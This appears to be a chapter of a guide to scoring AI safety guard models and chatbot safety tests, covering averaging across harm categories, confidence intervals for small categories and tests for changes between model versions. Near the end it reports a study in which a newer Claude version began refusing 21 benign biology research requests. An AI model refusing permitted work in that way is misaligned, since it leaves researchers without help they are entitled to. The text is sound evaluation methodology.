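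A developer who can adjust the cutoff can change either model's default balance of errors. If a guard's probabilities are accurate for the traffic it will receive, the rule with the lowest expected loss is to flag an item when its probability of being harmful exceeds 1 / (1 + λ). With λ at 64, that is about 1.5%. All six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag, the five above and the larger Qwen2.5-32B, were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by one fitted number, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

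Probabilities fitted on balanced data still need adjusting when harm is rare. At 1% prevalence, the developer should divide the odds from the balanced test by 99. With λ at 64, an item is worth flagging if its odds on the balanced scale exceed 99 / 64, a probability of about 61%. Applying the 1.5% cutoff to the unadjusted probabilities would flag far too many items.

### Which score for which question

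The last column lists what to report along with recall and specificity, which should accompany every score.

| Question | Score | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| How well does a classifier recognise each class, whatever the mix? | Balanced accuracy or J | The sources of the safe items, since easy ones raise specificity |
| Which judge can detect a small difference between models with a limited number of responses? | MCC, calculated at the violation rate expected in the models | The number of responses per model |
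| Which judge preserves most of the true difference in a very large test? | J | Recall and specificity separately for each tested model |
| Which classifier has the better balance of precision and recall on one fixed test set? | F1 for the unsafe class | Prevalence and the F1 from flagging everything |
| Do two annotators apply the labels in the same way? | Cohen's kappa | Agreement on each label, and recall and specificity for any annotator checked against a gold set |
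| Which model ranks unsafe items above safe ones, before anyone has chosen a cutoff? | ROC-AUC, or partial ROC-AUC if there is a limit on false alarms | Recall and specificity at a likely cutoff |
| Which model puts the most unsafe items at the top of a review queue? | PR-AUC on data with the natural mix | Prevalence, and results for each user group |
| Which guard should a company use? | Expected cost | Prevalence, the cost ratio, and the cost of flagging nothing |

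## Combining many harm categories into one number

A guard model tested on eight harm categories has eight recall values, and a chatbot tested on twelve kinds of hazardous prompt has twelve violation rates. Publications usually combine these results into one score so that readers can rank the models. The averaging rule can determine which model ranks first, but some publications omit the rule.

### The averaging rules

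Suppose a test has k categories. Let aᵢ be the model's score on category i, such as its recall, and let nᵢ be the number of items in that category.

- Pooled average = (n₁a₁ + … + nₖaₖ) / (n₁ + … + nₖ), also called the micro average.
- Equal-weight average = (a₁ + … + aₖ) / k, also called the macro average.
- Weighted average = v₁a₁ + … + vₖaₖ, where the tester chooses weights that add up to one, usually from real traffic or the severity of each harm.
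- Worst category = the lowest aᵢ.
- Geometric mean = (a₁ × … × aₖ)^(1/k).
- Harmonic mean = k / (1/a₁ + … + 1/aₖ).

In the earlier example, a new version of a model did slightly better on 900 harassment items and much worse on 100 self-harm items. Its pooled average rose from 81.0% to 82.5%, but its equal-weight average fell from 85.0% to 72.5%. The geometric and harmonic means fell slightly more, and the lowest category score fell from 80% to 60%.

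The rules differ more when there are many categories. The table shows a guard with 90% recall on nine categories and lower recall on the tenth. All ten categories have the same number of items.

| Recall on the tenth category | Pooled or equal-weight average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Worst category |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 50% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 83.3% | 50% |
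| 10% | 82.0% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 10% |
| 1% | 81.1% | 57.4% | 9.1% | 1% |

The geometric and harmonic means change sharply only when a category's score is close to zero. If a guard catches 90% of the items in each of nine categories but only half of the self-harm items, its harmonic mean is still 83%. Raising the self-harm score from 1% to 10% increases the harmonic mean about as much as raising it from 10% to 90%.

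### Pooled and equal-weight averages

A pooled average weights each harm category by its number of test items, which often depends on how the developers made the items rather than on how much the category matters. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an early benchmark from an industry consortium. Its developers made 43,090 prompts by inserting short phrases into templates. Because the hate templates also listed many protected groups, hate had 27,250 prompts (63%), while suicide and self-harm had 1,810 (4%). A pooled average would have been mostly a score for hate. A developer can also deliberately raise a pooled average by adding items to a category that the model already handles well.

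The consortium's next version, *AILuminate* (2025), has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, so the pooled and equal-weight averages are the same. Either average can still hide a bad result in one hazard. AILuminate grades a model by dividing its violation rate by that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". Suppose the reference system has a violation rate of 1% on every hazard. A model that matches it on 11 hazards but has a 6% rate on the twelfth would average 1.42% and earn an overall grade of "Good". Readers would see the problem only in AILuminate's separate grade for the twelfth hazard, which would be "Poor".

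When harms are divided into more categories, small gains in most of them can offset a larger loss in one. With k equally weighted categories, a one-point gain in k − 1 of them offsets a loss of k − 1 points in the remaining one. That is 11 points for AILuminate's 12 hazards and 43 points for SORRY-Bench's 44 categories. A developer can also raise the average by splitting a category where the model does well into several, or by merging two where it does badly.

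Equal weighting also assumes that every category is well defined. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares five safety classifiers on seven categories. On three of these, every classifier had an F1 between 0.29 and 0.42, whatever its size or design, which lowered the equal-weight averages to between 0.50 and 0.56. The paper suggests that the category definitions caused the low scores. If so, nearly half of the equal-weight score measures how well classifiers reproduce unclear labels.

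The choice between the two averages sometimes hardly matters. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of genetic sequences, has 100 tasks in 13 categories of very different sizes. Its pooled and equal-weight rankings of 40 models had a correlation of 0.988. The two rankings are likely to agree when the same models do well in most categories, but different guard models often do well in different categories.

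### Weights for traffic and severity

If each category is weighted by its share of real traffic, the average estimates the share of real requests that the model handles correctly. This assumes that the tester knows how common each category is, and rare but severe harms have almost no effect on the result. A company could also raise its score by taking the weights from a period, product or user group with few difficult requests.

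Severity weights are meant to correct for this, but someone has to judge how much worse one harm is than another. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific requests, gives each request a severity level from 1 to 5 and multiplies it by a rating of the response. The rating is zero for a refusal and otherwise runs from 0.25 to 1, depending on how usable the response is and how much new risk it adds. The least useful answer to a level-5 request therefore scores 1.25, higher than the 1.0 for the most useful answer to a level-1 request. That order may be right, but it depends on treating the levels as quantities, with level 5 exactly five times as bad as level 1.

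Modest weights often have little effect on the combined number. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives test items about building regulations a weight of 3 if they concern life safety, 2 for compliance and 1 for general matters. The weights changed the error rate by about 4%. The most they could have changed it, depending on which items had errors, was about 17%. Errors were only slightly more common on life-safety items, and in 87 of 95 runs the difference was within the margin of error.

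When a tester weights individual items, the size of each category still affects the score. In the guard-model benchmark below, self-harm has 173 of 43,393 unsafe items, so tripling the weight of each one raises the category's share of the score from 0.4% to 1.2%. A tester who wants self-harm to count for a fifth of the score should give the whole category a weight of 0.2. The tester should also publish the weights before running any model, because a developer who has seen the results can usually find weights that favour its own model.

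### The worst category and the harmonic mean

The v0.5 benchmark used the lowest of a model's seven hazard grades as its overall grade, to reduce the risk of overstating how safe the model was. Five of the 13 models tested were graded "high risk" overall, but only three of those had that grade on every hazard. Averaging the grades could have hidden the other two models' high-risk results.

Categories differ in difficulty, so a model's lowest raw score may belong to the hardest category. The v0.5 reference model gave unsafe responses to 3.0% of prompts about sex-related crimes and 0.3% of those about weapons. The benchmark therefore graded most results relative to the reference model's rate on the same hazard.

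Chance affects the worst-category score more when categories are small. Each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories has only ten prompts, so a model with a true accuracy of 90% in every category has a 96% chance of scoring 70% or lower in at least one. The worst-category score also stays the same when the model improves only in other categories, and a developer can raise it by merging the weakest category with a stronger one.

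Harmonic and geometric means are a compromise, since a weak category lowers them more than it lowers an ordinary average. HiveTrace's *Methodology* describes a leaderboard of guard models that uses both. Each dataset's score is the harmonic mean of recall and specificity, so a guard that flags everything or nothing scores zero on any dataset with both classes. The leaderboard takes the harmonic mean of the dataset scores in each group, such as jailbreak tests, and then the geometric mean of the group scores.

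The last formula requires a group's score to be above zero, and HiveTrace doesn't explain what happens otherwise. If the leaderboard left out groups with a score of zero, a guard that scored 0.90 on four groups and zero on a fifth would have a final score of 0.90, while a guard that scored 0.01 on the fifth would have a final score of 0.37. HiveTrace also publishes no sample sizes or margins of error, and warns that small differences in rank may not be significant.

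### Two formulas called macro-F1

Averaging is harder for F1, because it already combines precision and recall. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use the same name for two formulas:

- Averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class. The macro-F1 figures in earlier chapters use this formula.
- F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of two numbers, the average precision over all classes and the average recall over all classes.

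The guard model in the earlier worked example has precision 0.30 and recall 0.80 on the unsafe class, and precision 0.99 and recall 0.90 on the safe class. Its averaged F1 is 0.69, but its F1 of averages is 0.73. Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and that the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class.

The gap between averaged F1 and the F1 of averages can approach 0.5 when a classifier strongly favours one class. Suppose a guard flags all 100 unsafe prompts in a test and also 10,000 of the 10,100 safe ones. Its averaged F1 is 0.02, but its F1 of averages is 0.505. The two formulas can also rank classifiers differently. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, making a classifier favour one class raised its F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered its averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

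Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds one advantage in F1 of averages: random guessing among k classes scores 1/k whatever the class mix. But it can't be split into a contribution from each class, so it is a poor choice for finding a weak category.

Readers can often work out which macro-F1 formula a publication used. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with three classes, where average precision is 80.1%, average recall is 74.4% and macro-F1 is 75.7%. The harmonic mean of average precision and recall is 77.1%, so the reported macro-F1 must be the average of the per-class F1 scores. Micro-F1, which pools the counts from all classes, is 80.0%, the same as accuracy. The two are always equal when each item has exactly one label, because every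 mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another.

### False alarms without a harm category

A tester can calculate recall for each harm category because every unsafe prompt belongs to at least one, but safe prompts often belong to none. If a guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" flags a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, the tester can't assign the false alarm to a category. Category scores therefore tend to cover only misses.

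*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) calculates micro and macro F1 over 15 harm categories, using only truly unsafe items. This separates a guard's ability to identify the right harm from its ability to detect harm at all. But a guard could assign a harm category to every safe prompt without lowering either score.

Averaging over data sources can cause a similar gap. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark, has some sources with only attacks and some with only benign items. Its equal-weight F1 leaves out single-class sources where F1 is undefined, so false alarms on a benign-only source can lower the pooled F1 without changing the equal-weight F1. *Gate AI* reports both scores and treats a large gap between them as a reason to examine the sources.

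A tester can partly solve the problem by writing safe prompts that resemble each kind of harm, such as questions about safe medicine doses for the self-harm category. Each category then has its own false-alarm rate. Otherwise, the report has to give the false-alarm rate on all safe prompts next to the category scores.

A tester may count an unsafe response under a hazard that doesn't match the harm in the response. AILuminate counts each violation under the hazard of the prompt, although a prompt about defamation may lead to a response that helps with a different crime. Its hazard grades therefore show which kinds of prompts lead to unsafe responses, which is not quite the same as which harms the model produces.

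### A benchmark of 14 guard models

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 items from four sources. Their results show how much the averaging rule can matter.

| Source | Safe items | Unsafe items | Share of unsafe items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 35,938 | 31,583 | 72.8% |
| BeaverTails | 0 | 11,553 | 26.6% |
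| StrongREJECT | 0 | 154 | 0.35% |
| HarmBench | 0 | 103 | 0.24% |

The paper ranks the models by pooled recall. Qwen Guard comes first with 84.0%, nearly seven points ahead of Nemotron Safety. We added the last column in the next table by recalculating the paper's results with each source given a quarter of the weight.

| Model | Pooled recall | RealToxicityPrompts | BeaverTails | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | Equal weight by source |
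|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 80.1% | 94.8% | 54.5% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 73.0% | 88.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 90.1% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.9% |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 62.2% | 94.2% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 62.4% | 85.6% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 86.8% |

Qwen Guard missed 70 of the 154 StrongREJECT prompts, while the other four caught all of them. Catching those 70 would have raised its pooled recall by only 0.16 points. When the sources are weighted equally, Qwen Guard drops from first to last of these five, and to sixth of all 14. Catching the 70 prompts would have put it back in first place, with 93.7% recall.

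Neither ranking is clearly right. Equal weights give each StrongREJECT prompt about 205 times the influence of an unsafe item from RealToxicityPrompts, and they apply to data sources rather than kinds of harm. But the pooled score hides the 70 misses, which a company should want to know about if it expects direct requests for forbidden material like those in StrongREJECT.

#### Equal weights for the harm categories

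Harsh and colleagues also divide the unsafe items into eight harm categories. Weighting the categories equally keeps Qwen Guard first, with an average recall of 85.4%, but changes the order further down the list, as seen in the results for three weaker models. The specificity figures and the four rows that combine the eight categories were recalculated from the paper's tables.

| Score | EthicalEye | PoliteGuard | GuardReasoner |
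|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pooled recall | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.511 |
| Equal-weight recall, eight categories | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean of the eight | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Harmonic mean of the eight | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Worst category | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Specificity | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

Each of the three models ranks first under at least one rule for combining the categories. EthicalEye leads on pooled recall because it catches about 90% of harassment and profanity, which are common in RealToxicityPrompts, but it catches only 19% of violence. GuardReasoner leads on the equal-weight average. PoliteGuard leads on the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the worst category because its results vary less across categories.

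PoliteGuard's recall is even across harm categories, but this has little value because the model is barely better than guessing. It is a politeness classifier, and it flags 54% of safe items and 59% of unsafe ones. Rules that favour balance between categories can easily favour a model that flags a large share of everything.

The comparison with GuardReasoner is uncertain because one of the paper's appendix tables implies a pooled recall of 0.61 for it, not 0.51. At 0.61, GuardReasoner would come first under pooled recall as well. This discrepancy doesn't affect the reversal between EthicalEye and PoliteGuard.

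Readers can't reproduce the pooled recall from the category results either. The published category counts add up to 78,380, but only 43,393 items are unsafe, so the counts probably include safe items too.

#### The case for ranking by recall

Harsh and colleagues rank guards by recall because they consider a missed harm more dangerous than a false alarm. They also show why precision is a poor substitute. ShieldGemma has the highest precision, 82.2%, but misses 54.5% of unsafe items, and GPT-OSS Safeguard has a precision of 80.7% but misses 75.1%.

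But a program that flags everything would come first on this benchmark, with a recall of 100%. Its F1 would be 0.707, higher than that of eight of the 14 guards.

Harsh and colleagues don't report specificity, but we can calculate it from their ROC-AUC figures, which equal balanced accuracy for guards that give yes-or-no answers. Doubling the ROC-AUC and subtracting recall gives a specificity of 0.69 for Nemotron Safety and 0.54 for Qwen Guard, which means Qwen Guard wrongly flags 46% of the safe items. Nemotron Safety ranks first by balanced accuracy and Qwen Guard ranks seventh. The paper's precision figures are consistent with these values, but its chart of confusion matrices shows lower specificity for every model except Qwen Guard, which would put Qwen Guard second.

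Much of Qwen Guard's lead comes from Harsh and colleagues' decision to count its third label, "controversial", as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have cut the model's recall from 84.0% to 46.8% and moved it from first place to tenth, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.70 instead of 0.69. The decision therefore affected how readily the model flags text much more than how well it separates the two classes.

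The low specificity does not prove that Qwen Guard would flag 46% of ordinary messages. An automated tool scored each text in RealToxicityPrompts for toxicity from 0 to 1, and Harsh and colleagues counted scores up to 0.5 as safe. About 79% of these "safe" items scored above 0.3, so most were borderline. Someone choosing between Qwen Guard and Nemotron Safety would need to test both on ordinary messages.

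### HARMONY, an index of evenness

A tester can keep the pooled average and add a second number that shows how well the average represents the parts. *The Flaw of Averages* proposes an index called HARMONY, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes five steps to calculate.

1. Divide the benchmark into k groups, or subdomains. The researchers do this separately for each model, by grouping questions for which it predicts similar words. Fixed groups, such as harm categories, also work.
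2. Calculate each group's share of the items, wᵢ, its accuracy, aᵢ, and the pooled average, μ.
3. Measure how close each group is to the average with a bell-shaped function, or kernel: Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²). A group at the average gets 1, and a distant group gets almost 0. The bandwidth b sets how quickly the value falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance between the groups' accuracies and their median, with a minimum of 0.02.
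4. Multiply each group's share by its closeness, and rescale the results to add up to one: pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ).
5. Calculate the entropy of these values, which measures how evenly they are spread, and divide by its maximum: HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k.

The index is 1 if all the groups have the same size and accuracy, and close to 0 if nearly all the weight falls on one group.

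The researchers calculated HARMONY for 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness. HARMONY tended to vary more between models on benchmarks where its average was low (correlation −0.785). To test whether a low value was a useful warning, the researchers removed questions that were very similar to others, which raised HARMONY. Accuracy often changed significantly on benchmarks that had started with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, but stayed fairly stable on those that had started high. This could have been because the researchers removed more questions from the benchmarks with low HARMONY, but they found the same pattern when they removed the same share from every benchmark.

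These results suggest that HARMONY can identify benchmarks whose totals depend on an uneven mix of questions. Safety testers worry instead about a small category with very poor results. For example, a test might have five harm categories, with 1% of the items in self-harm and 24.75% in each of the other four.

| Recall | Pooled average | Equal-weight average | Worst category | HARMONY |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
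| 90% on all five | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% | 0.89 |
| 0% on self-harm, 90% on the rest | 89.1% | 72.0% | 0% | 0.86 |
| 10% on all five | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10% | 0.89 |

When the guard stops catching any self-harm items, HARMONY falls by only 0.03. This contradicts the researchers' claim in an appendix that the index is particularly sensitive to small regions with poor results. The weights in step 4 depend on category size, so self-harm contributed little to the index, and losing that contribution barely changes it. A guard that misses 90% of the items in every harm category gets the same value as one that catches 90%, because HARMONY measures only how evenly a guard performs across categories.

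The index can also stay the same while the gap between categories grows. In the example with 900 harassment items and 100 self-harm items, HARMONY is 0.17 for both the old version and the new one, although the gap grew from 10 points to 25. The bandwidth grows in proportion to the gap and cancels it out. HARMONY may therefore help a developer choose or revise a benchmark, but it's a poor way to detect a failing category. The researchers recommend using it alongside subdomain results.

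### When one number is defensible

Before choosing an average, a tester should check whether one model is at least as good as the other in every harm category and on safe prompts. If so, it scores at least as high under every averaging rule above, so the choice of average can't reverse the ranking. Qwen Guard has higher recall than Nemotron Safety in seven of the eight categories. If those seven had equal weights, Nemotron Safety would have higher average recall only if profanity, the eighth category, counted for nearly half of the score. But Nemotron Safety also raises fewer false alarms, so neither model is better on everything.

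When each model does better in some categories, testers can justify a single number if they use it to answer a specific question and fixed the weights in advance. For example, a company might weight categories by expected traffic and how serious a mistake would be. For any category where failure would be unacceptable, it should also set a minimum score, include enough test items to check it, and reject any model that falls below it, whatever the model's average. A single number is also reasonable for a rough ranking if the models rank in the same order by pooled average, equal-weight average and worst-category score.

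The combined score should always appear with the recall and number of unsafe items for each category, the false-alarm rate on safe items, and the source of those safe items. The publication should also name the averaging rule and say what received equal weight, because "macro average" could mean an average over classes, harm categories or data sources. If there is room for only one more number, the worst category's score, with its item count, is usually the most useful.

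## Testing small categories and changes between model versions

A minimum score for a harm category is only useful if the test has enough items in that category to show whether a model meets it. The rarest harms usually have the fewest items, so chance alone can move their scores by several points. When a new model version scores lower in a small category, the drop may also be due to chance, such as a handful of borderline responses, rather than a real change.

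### The interval around one score

Suppose a guard model catches 18 of 20 self-harm prompts. Its score is 90%, but another 20 prompts of the same kind could easily have given 80% or 100%. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the score, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true score in 95% of repeated tests. The usual formula comes from the normal distribution:

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

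Here, s is the observed score, n is the number of items, and the square root is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this approach for language-model tests and asked developers to report the number of questions and the standard error with every score. The formula works well on large tests, but for 18 out of 20 it gives a range of 76.9% to 103.1%, which includes impossible scores. For 20 out of 20, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model is perfect.

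The second failure matters more for safety, because good models often have perfect scores in small categories. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, it has a 60.5% chance of passing all 50 items in a category. The formula then gives a range of 100% to 100%, which excludes the true score of 99%. The 95% interval would therefore contain the true score less than 40% of the time.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several formulas for confidence intervals on simulated data with between 3 and 100 items and true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals from the normal-approximation formula contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the test items, also did badly. A simple Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval performed well.

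The Wilson interval includes every true score that would make the observed result unsurprising. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (s + z² / 2n) / (1 + z² / n)

half-width = z × √(s(1 − s) / n + z² / 4n²) / (1 + z² / n)

The centre lies slightly closer to 50% than the observed score, and the limits never go below 0% or above 100%.

| Items | 90% observed: normal formula | 90% observed: Wilson | Width in points | 100% observed: Wilson | Width in points |
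|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 27.3 | 83.9% to 100% | 16.1 |
| 50 | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 17.0 | 92.9% to 100% | 7.1 |
| 200 | 85.8% to 94.2% | 85.1% to 93.4% | 8.4 | 98.1% to 100% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% | 3.7 | 99.6% to 100% | 0.4 |

The two formulas nearly agree at 1,000 items. Bowyer and colleagues give no cutoff above which the normal formula is safe, and argue that none is needed, since the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate and no worse on large tests. The Wilson interval suits recall, specificity and violation rates, which are all simple proportions. F1 is not a proportion of a fixed set of items, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, calculated by simulating many plausible confusion matrices and finding F1 for each.

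### Zero failures and the rule of three

When a model passes all n items in a test, a tester can use the rule of three to estimate the highest plausible failure rate as roughly 3 / n. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of no failures is (1 − r)ⁿ, and the rule comes from setting this to 5% and solving for r. With 50 items and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

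The rule of three gives a slightly lower limit than the Wilson interval (6% against 7.1% for no failures in 50 items) because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The limit is about 4.7 / n with one failure and about 6.3 / n with two.

The HarmBench set described earlier has 25 harassment items, so a model that handled all of them safely could still fail on about 12% of similar requests. A SORRY-Bench category has only ten prompts, so the figure is 30% by the rule of three and 26% by the exact calculation. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no failures. Likewise, the crash study's ten fatal test cases were too few to give a firm estimate.

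### Counting independent items

These formulas assume that test items are independent. Safety tests often break this assumption by rewording one harmful request ten times, translating it into several languages or placing it inside a series of jailbreak templates. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so ten variants provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

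Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which accounts for how correlated the results are within each group of related items. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. With only a few groups, the clustered formula also gives intervals that are too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, only a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable at every size tested.

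Counting repeated runs of the same task as separate tasks makes the standard error too small. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The standard error is 2.5 points if the 400 runs are treated as separate tasks, but 7.3 points if they are grouped by task. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the model performs on those 20 tasks, but they don't show how it would perform on others.

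NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Safety testers nearly always care about generalized accuracy, because users will not send the exact prompts in the test.

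Published error bars are often too short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that developers who draw error bars usually extend them by one standard error in each direction. These bars show a 68% interval, and readers who mistake it for a 95% interval will see differences that the data don't support. The post also reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test.

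### Borrowing strength from other categories

A tester with many small categories can use partial pooling, which moves each category's estimate towards the overall average. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(n × category score + m × overall score) / (n + m)

where m is the weight of the overall score, measured in items. A statistical model estimates m from how much the categories differ. If they have similar scores, m is large and the estimates move a long way.

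Suppose the overall score is 90% and m is 30. A category where the model passes 14 of 20 items has a raw score of 70% and a pooled estimate of 82%. If the model passes 140 of 200, the raw score is the same but the estimate is 72.6%, because a category's own score gets more weight when it has more items.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that applies this idea to several levels at once, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subject areas. The paper recommends it for tests with fewer than 20 results per group. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes partial pooling as more stable than either merging all the groups or treating them separately, particularly when the groups differ in size. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025)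 gives an example with three tasks in which the bootstrap misses a real difference between two models because one task has few questions. Partial pooling reduces the noise from that task.

Partial pooling can make a model look safer than it is. If a model's true score on self-harm is 70%, the method makes this small category look 12 points better because it adjusts the score toward results for other harms. This adjustment is justified only if the categories are similar enough that a good score on one is evidence about another. That may be true of two kinds of fraud, but it is much less likely for copyright and self-harm. Partial pooling is useful for tracking dozens of small categories and deciding which need more items. When deciding whether to release a model, testers should rely on each category's own results. They should publish the raw counts in either case.

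### Negative flips

Testers learn more about a new version by running it and the old version on the same items. They can then count negative flips, which are items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and positive flips, which are the reverse. The change in the score depends only on the difference between the two counts, so it can be small even when many items flip.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found an extreme case when they used a language model to improve another model's instructions. On 49 legal questions, the new instructions fixed eight answers and broke nine, leaving one fewer correct answer overall. Mitra and Mahmud also cite a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues on toxicity detection across updates to hosted models. In that study, 10.9% of individual predictions got worse, and in 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some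 previously correct predictions became wrong.

Publications use different denominators for the negative flip rate. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the old version got right, while the 10.9% above is a percentage of individual predictions. Readers should check which denominator a publication uses before comparing rates.

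Some flips happen even when the version stays the same, because language models give different answers to the same prompt and judges are inconsistent. The tester can measure this by running the old version twice and counting flips between the runs. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a similar check. Both versions also need the same judge with the same instructions, or differences in judging will cause some of the flips.

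### The exact McNemar test

Suppose two versions of a chatbot respond to the same 50 self-harm prompts. Some responses may change from safe to unsafe, and others from unsafe to safe. The McNemar test checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Old version safe** | 38 | 8 | 46 |
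| **Old version unsafe** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The score falls from 92% to 80%. The exact test has four steps.

1. Set aside the 40 items on which the versions agree, since they can't show which version is better.
2. Count the flips in each direction: eight negative and two positive.
3. Assume that the versions are equally safe. Each of the ten flips is then equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss.
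4. Calculate the chance of a split at least this uneven. Eight or more heads in ten tosses has a probability of 56 / 1,024, or 0.055. Doubling it to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.109.

This p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the 12-point fall is not statistically significant. The result depends on the number of flips as well as the two scores, as the next table shows for the same fall from 92% to 80%.

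| Negative flips | Positive flips | p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.180 |

A reader who has only the two scores therefore can't run the test. Two totals can also be almost the same even though most of the flips go one way. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares how often different kinds of pushback change a model's answer. In one model, the overall rates for two kinds differed by less than a percentage point, but among questions where only one of the two changed the answer, the odds ratio was 0.30.

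A two-sided test needs at least six flips, all in the same direction, to give a significant result, because five give a p-value of 0.0625. In a SORRY-Bench category, six of the ten prompts would have to flip. A one-sided test that checks only for a fall needs five. *ARGORA* (2026), a system in which language models argue about an answer, uses a one-sided test to check whether the argument corrects more answers than it makes wrong. A one-sided test is also reasonable for a safety release, provided the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

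*RefusalBench* (2026) compared three versions of Claude Opus on 141 biology prompts. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, no prompt changed from mostly answered to mostly refused or the reverse. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts became mostly refused and none became mostly answered (p-value below one in four million). Twenty-one of the 23 were benign research requests, and the model had become no better at recognising harmful ones.

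The researchers ran each prompt five times and also applied the test to individual attempts, which gave 112 flips. Those attempts are not independent, so the comparison of 23 prompts is better evidence, though both lead to the same conclusion here. However, taking the majority result for each prompt can hide an increase in danger, because a model that goes from no unsafe responses in five attempts to two is still counted as "safe" on that prompt.

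It is better to average the runs for each item, subtract the old version's average from the new one's, and calculate an interval from those differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows the benefit on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. A tester who compares two typical models as if they had answered different questions needs a gap of about 11 points for significance. Pairing the answers by question reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that random variation in the answers usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does, which is why repeated runs are worth the extra computation.

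Miller warns against reducing this variation by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its responses are. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, so the test would no longer measure the model people use.

### Testing many categories at once

A tester who checks eight categories at the 5% level has up to a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed. With 44 categories, the chance can be as high as 90%.

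The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with eight categories and a threshold of 0.05, a result needs a p-value below 0.00625. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 8, the next with 0.05 / 7, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it marks as significant, which suits a search through hundreds of items.

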